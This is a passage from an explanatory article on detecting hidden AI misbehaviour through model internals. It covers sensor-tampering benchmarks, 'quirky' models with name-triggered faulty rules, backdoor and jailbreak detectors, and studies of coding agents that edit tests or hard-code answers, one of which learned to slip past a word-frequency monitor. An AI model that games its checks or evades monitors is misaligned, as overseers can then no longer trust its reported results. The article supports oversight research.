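| Dirtiness probing | Trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, real and fake together | Fakes may look stranger than honest successes |
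| Probing after concept erasure | Removes the direction in the activations that tracks "all measurements look good", then trains a probe on trusted cases | What remains may track the real outcome |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trains the prediction "all measurements look good" without using untrusted positives | The model may base this prediction on the diamond and not on tampering |

(The paper's prose describes exclusion fine-tuning as leaving out the untrusted *negatives*. Its formula leaves out the positives, which is what the idea requires, since the fakes are among them.)

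On the diamond dataset, all four methods beat the baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling, a probe trained on the true answers. According to its results section, none came close, but according to its summary table, all four did. On the stories, the three probes beat the baselines but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. On text properties, the evidence probe and the dirtiness probe beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling. No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

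The last two datasets were also hard for the underlying models. The AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would look good was 0.93 on the diamond dataset and 0.91 on the stories, but only 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness. A model that can't predict the measurements may not represent the tampering either, so a method's failure on these datasets is weaker evidence against it.

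On three datasets, the dirtiness probe tended to rate fake successes as stranger than honest ones, although both kinds of untrusted positive are unfamiliar. This gives ARC some support against Matolcsi's doubt that any boundary could group honest novelty with ordinary days and still exclude tampering. But researchers wrote the diamond dataset's templates by hand, and none of its honest defences is nearly as strange as a battle between nanobots.

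Some probes trained on the simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the harder ones, so they ranked fakes above real successes. Whatever marked a success in the simple stories was more common in the harder stories' fakes than in their honest plans.

### Learning from tampering that failed

The evidence probe did best on the stories and on text properties. Like the proposal to remove parts of a plan, it relies on incomplete tampering to leave contradictions. Suppose the protector in the earlier example fakes the shine and the printout but leaves out the hard rock. After the theft, two measurements look good and the hardness measurement doesn't, so the developers know something is wrong. The model's activations on this code probably represent the faked shine, as they do on the code that fakes all three measurements. A probe that learns to recognise the faked shine will flag both pieces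 of code.

But training doesn't force the probe to learn that feature. The model also represents what each measurement will show, so the probe could learn "the measurements disagree" instead. It would then do perfectly in training but classify every fake as real, because in a fake all the measurements agree. Similarly, the human simulator and the direct translator do equally well in training. Still, the probe's success on some datasets means that what it learned there was at least partly about tampering.

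The method relies on failed tampering looking like tampering, but in the function dataset it doesn't. One fake positive in that dataset is a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A program that passes some tests and fails others usually has an ordinary bug, so a probe trained on such programs learns to recognise bugs. Roger and colleagues note that neither this dataset nor the text properties dataset contains failed attempts that leave strong evidence of tampering, and they consider both less realistic for that reason.

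The evidence probe could also flag a vault in which a thief attacked the cameras and the AI system stopped him, since the plan would contain many of the same traces. The benchmark barely tests this, because Roger and colleagues removed cases from the diamond dataset's evaluation set if the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without the diamond. Such cases made up half of the data they generated. They also used fixed datasets, so no planner was searching for plans that the detectors would miss.

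### Carrying trust over to harder cases

A detector of unusual activations must meet different requirements for the two aims that Christiano distinguishes: catching a model that behaved well only because it was in training, and solving ELK. For the first aim, people who can check any case with enough effort can build a trusted set broad enough that the detector can flag everything outside it.

For ELK, the detector has to decide whether to trust the sensors in harder cases that people can't check, so it needs some further guide, such as the common cause behind several sensors' readings. Exclusion fine-tuning, which Christiano helped Redwood devise, is a crude attempt to use that common cause. Its failure on the stories, text properties and function correctness is therefore evidence against simple versions of the two-sensor repair. However, exclusion fine-tuning computes no explanations, so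 these results don't test the repair itself.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, studied a version of the harder problem without measurements. It trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For example, a question might ask whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a million people. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the same output can come from two different methods. A detector trained only on questions that mention Alice must then flag those that mention Bob.

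In early experiments, EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple detector, but that detector could have succeeded just by noticing which name was in the question. Later experiments used 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. The trusted cases were the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases were the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind, so honest test cases differed from the trusted cases in both name and difficulty.

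In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They combined several kinds of feature with several scoring rules. The simplest feature was the model's activations. Another, attribution, estimates how much the answer would change if the output of part of the model were replaced with its average. Attribution is closer than activations to a reason for the answer, and it resembles Christiano's suggestion of fixing a quantity at its average over the trusted cases.

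One scoring rule, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted cases vary in that direction. The other, the local outlier factor, is one of the neighbour-based methods from the water-treatment study. With either rule, detectors on Mistral averaged between 0.81 and 0.86 across the tasks. Those on Llama averaged between 0.63 and 0.77. The results varied far more from task to task, as the averages over all detectors show:

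| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

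Some of the low scores aren't good evidence against the detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for the science questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so there was little for a detector to find. The science questions were also accidentally flawed, because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for population and sentiment, and most detectors still did no better than guessing on those tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

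The questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer most closely match the vault, since only the method differs. The local outlier factor applied to Mistral's activations scored 0.841 on these questions, slightly higher than the 0.807 it scored on questions where their answers differ. This supports a basic assumption of the approach, that different reasons for the same output can leave different traces inside a model.

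Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face), yet the detectors averaged 0.878 on this task and the best reached 0.999. Since the model wasn't using the faulty rule, the detectors can't have been detecting it and were probably responding to the kind of name. This may also explain some of their success on other tasks. The equivalent in the vault would be flagging every plan that mentions a stranger, whether or not he touches the camera.

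Attribution should help with this because it measures only what affects the answer, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Across all tasks, attribution did about as well as activations on Mistral and somewhat worse on Llama. It clearly helped on one task, in which Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In EleutherAI's first round of tests, the local outlier factor scored 0.925 on that task with attribution and 0.513 with plain activations.

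The researchers also looked directly for the part of the model that switches between Alice and Bob. They swapped activations between pairs of questions that differed only in the name, and found that one connection between the last two feed-forward blocks (layers that process each position in the text separately) seemed to matter a great deal on several tasks. Their attribution detectors couldn't have found this connection because they covered only attention heads, which move information between positions. The swap can't serve as a detector because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, but it suggests that these models have a mechanism to detect and that the detectors were partly applied to the wrong components.

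EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* covers the Llama tests and two methods that describe activations in more elaborate ways. One uses a normalising flow, a network that transforms a complicated distribution into a simple one. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, which describes each set of activations with a small number of features from a large dictionary. Neither did noticeably better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because these methods might not reliably detect unusual model behaviour that matters in practice, and gave the work a lower priority.

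The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall spread. No detector did well when the squared distance was less than a hundredth of the total variance. Developers can't calculate this ratio in advance, because they would need known examples of the behaviour they are trying to find.

Detectors did better when they could study the whole batch of unlabeled test questions before judging any of them. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Bob always uses the same rule for a given task, so his questions form a group that stands out in the batch. A vault's owner could use such a detector against a planner that repeats one trick, but only after the planner had used the trick many times.

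### From a good score to a useful alarm

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most anomalies when its owner needs to keep false alarms rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the owner accepts a false alarm on 1% of normal cases, the detector will catch only about a fifth of the anomalies.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that use a model's internal states to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Several of these real detectors caught far fewer attacks than the bell-curve calculation implies. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, the share caught rose from 11% to 100% while the false-alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Mistral, the share caught in that family ranged from none to all depending on which reference prompts the researchers drew, although the overall AUROC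 changed little. The study tested jailbreaks rather than sensor tampering, but the finding matters for any test that judges new cases against a sample of known ones. With such a test, two owners with equally good trusted cases might get opposite verdicts on the same plan.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests what happens when the reference cases contain the anomaly. The detector must recognise images that set off a backdoor in a classifier. With clean trusted images, its three variants scored 0.984, 0.997 and 0.968. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger, the scores fell to 0.931, 0.878 and 0.908. When 5% carried a different trigger, the scores were almost the same as with clean images. This fits the earlier argument that contamination mainly protects tampering of the same kind from detection. However, the decline was gradual, whereas ARC's rule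 for separate reasons changes its verdict abruptly once a kind of tampering exceeds the tolerance.

### Coding agents that edit their own tests

Tampering now also occurs in ordinary use of language models. A coding agent that has to make its program pass a test can change the test instead of fixing the program. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the task.

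Two 2026 studies look for reward hacking in a model's activations while it is still writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on different amounts of reward-hacking data. They trained their monitor using only the versions where this data made up 0% or 100% of the training examples, then applied the monitor to versions with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90%. This tests whether a monitor trained on the two extremes can recognise milder cases.

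Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, label what the agent did in each attempt. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which had up to three turns per problem. In some attempts it could edit the tests. In others it could only cheat through the program, for example by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the attempts, with the help of hidden tests that the agent never saw. The monitors then had to rank cheating attempts above honest ones at the same problem:

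| Monitor | AUROC with editable tests | AUROC with read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the attempt | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| 22 simple features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations while the agent writes | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and file features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined monitor caught 99% of the cheating. This result is far better than EleutherAI's, but the problem is easier in two ways. The monitors learned from 26,329 labelled examples of cheating, whereas ARC's test has to work without any. And when the tests were editable, 98% of the cheating attempts changed the test file, so, unlike in the vault, anyone could find the evidence by comparing the files. The study is evidence that activations carry information about tampering as it happens, but it doesn't show that a detector trained only on honest work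 would detect it.

The monitors' performance also depended heavily on how the training data was labelled. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to recognise all attempts at cheating and others to recognise only successful ones. With editable tests, the monitors trained on all attempts scored between 0.946 and 0.998 at detecting attempts, while those trained on successes scored between 0.133 and 0.650, mostly worse than guessing. Only 294 of the 11,003 cheating attempts in that part of the training data had succeeded, so the labels taught the second group to treat nearly all cheating as acceptable. This agrees with the reasoning behind Redwood's evidence probe, that failed tampering is valuable training data, and shows that a detector can fail badly if developers label failed tampering as normal.

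The agent's instructions limit what one can conclude about models that cheat unprompted. Jiang and colleagues told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". In the read-only attempts, they added that recognising the inputs and printing the answers would count as success. When they removed this permission, the cheating rate fell to about 1%. An agent that hides a shortcut from its developers may leave different traces from one that takes a permitted one.

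Unlike Redwood's benchmark, the study also lets the agent adapt to the monitor. In a further round of training, the agent earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost points in proportion to the monitor's score. When the maximum penalty was half a point, a cheat that passed still earned at least 0.5, while an honest failure earned 0. With that penalty, 81% of the passing solutions involved cheating, about the same as with no monitor. With maximum penalties of 2 or 10 points, the share fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the agent produced several times as many honest solutions that passed.

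A monitor that used only word frequencies did much worse under the same pressure. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 over 240 training steps as the agent learned to cheat in code with almost no comments, and cheating reappeared in 46% of the passing solutions. A monitor based on activations, which wasn't used in that training, still flagged 96% of these cheats. Activations were therefore harder to disguise than wording, at least for a small model over a few hundred steps. Jiang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who deliberately tries to deceive the monitor, and the vault's owner has to expect one.
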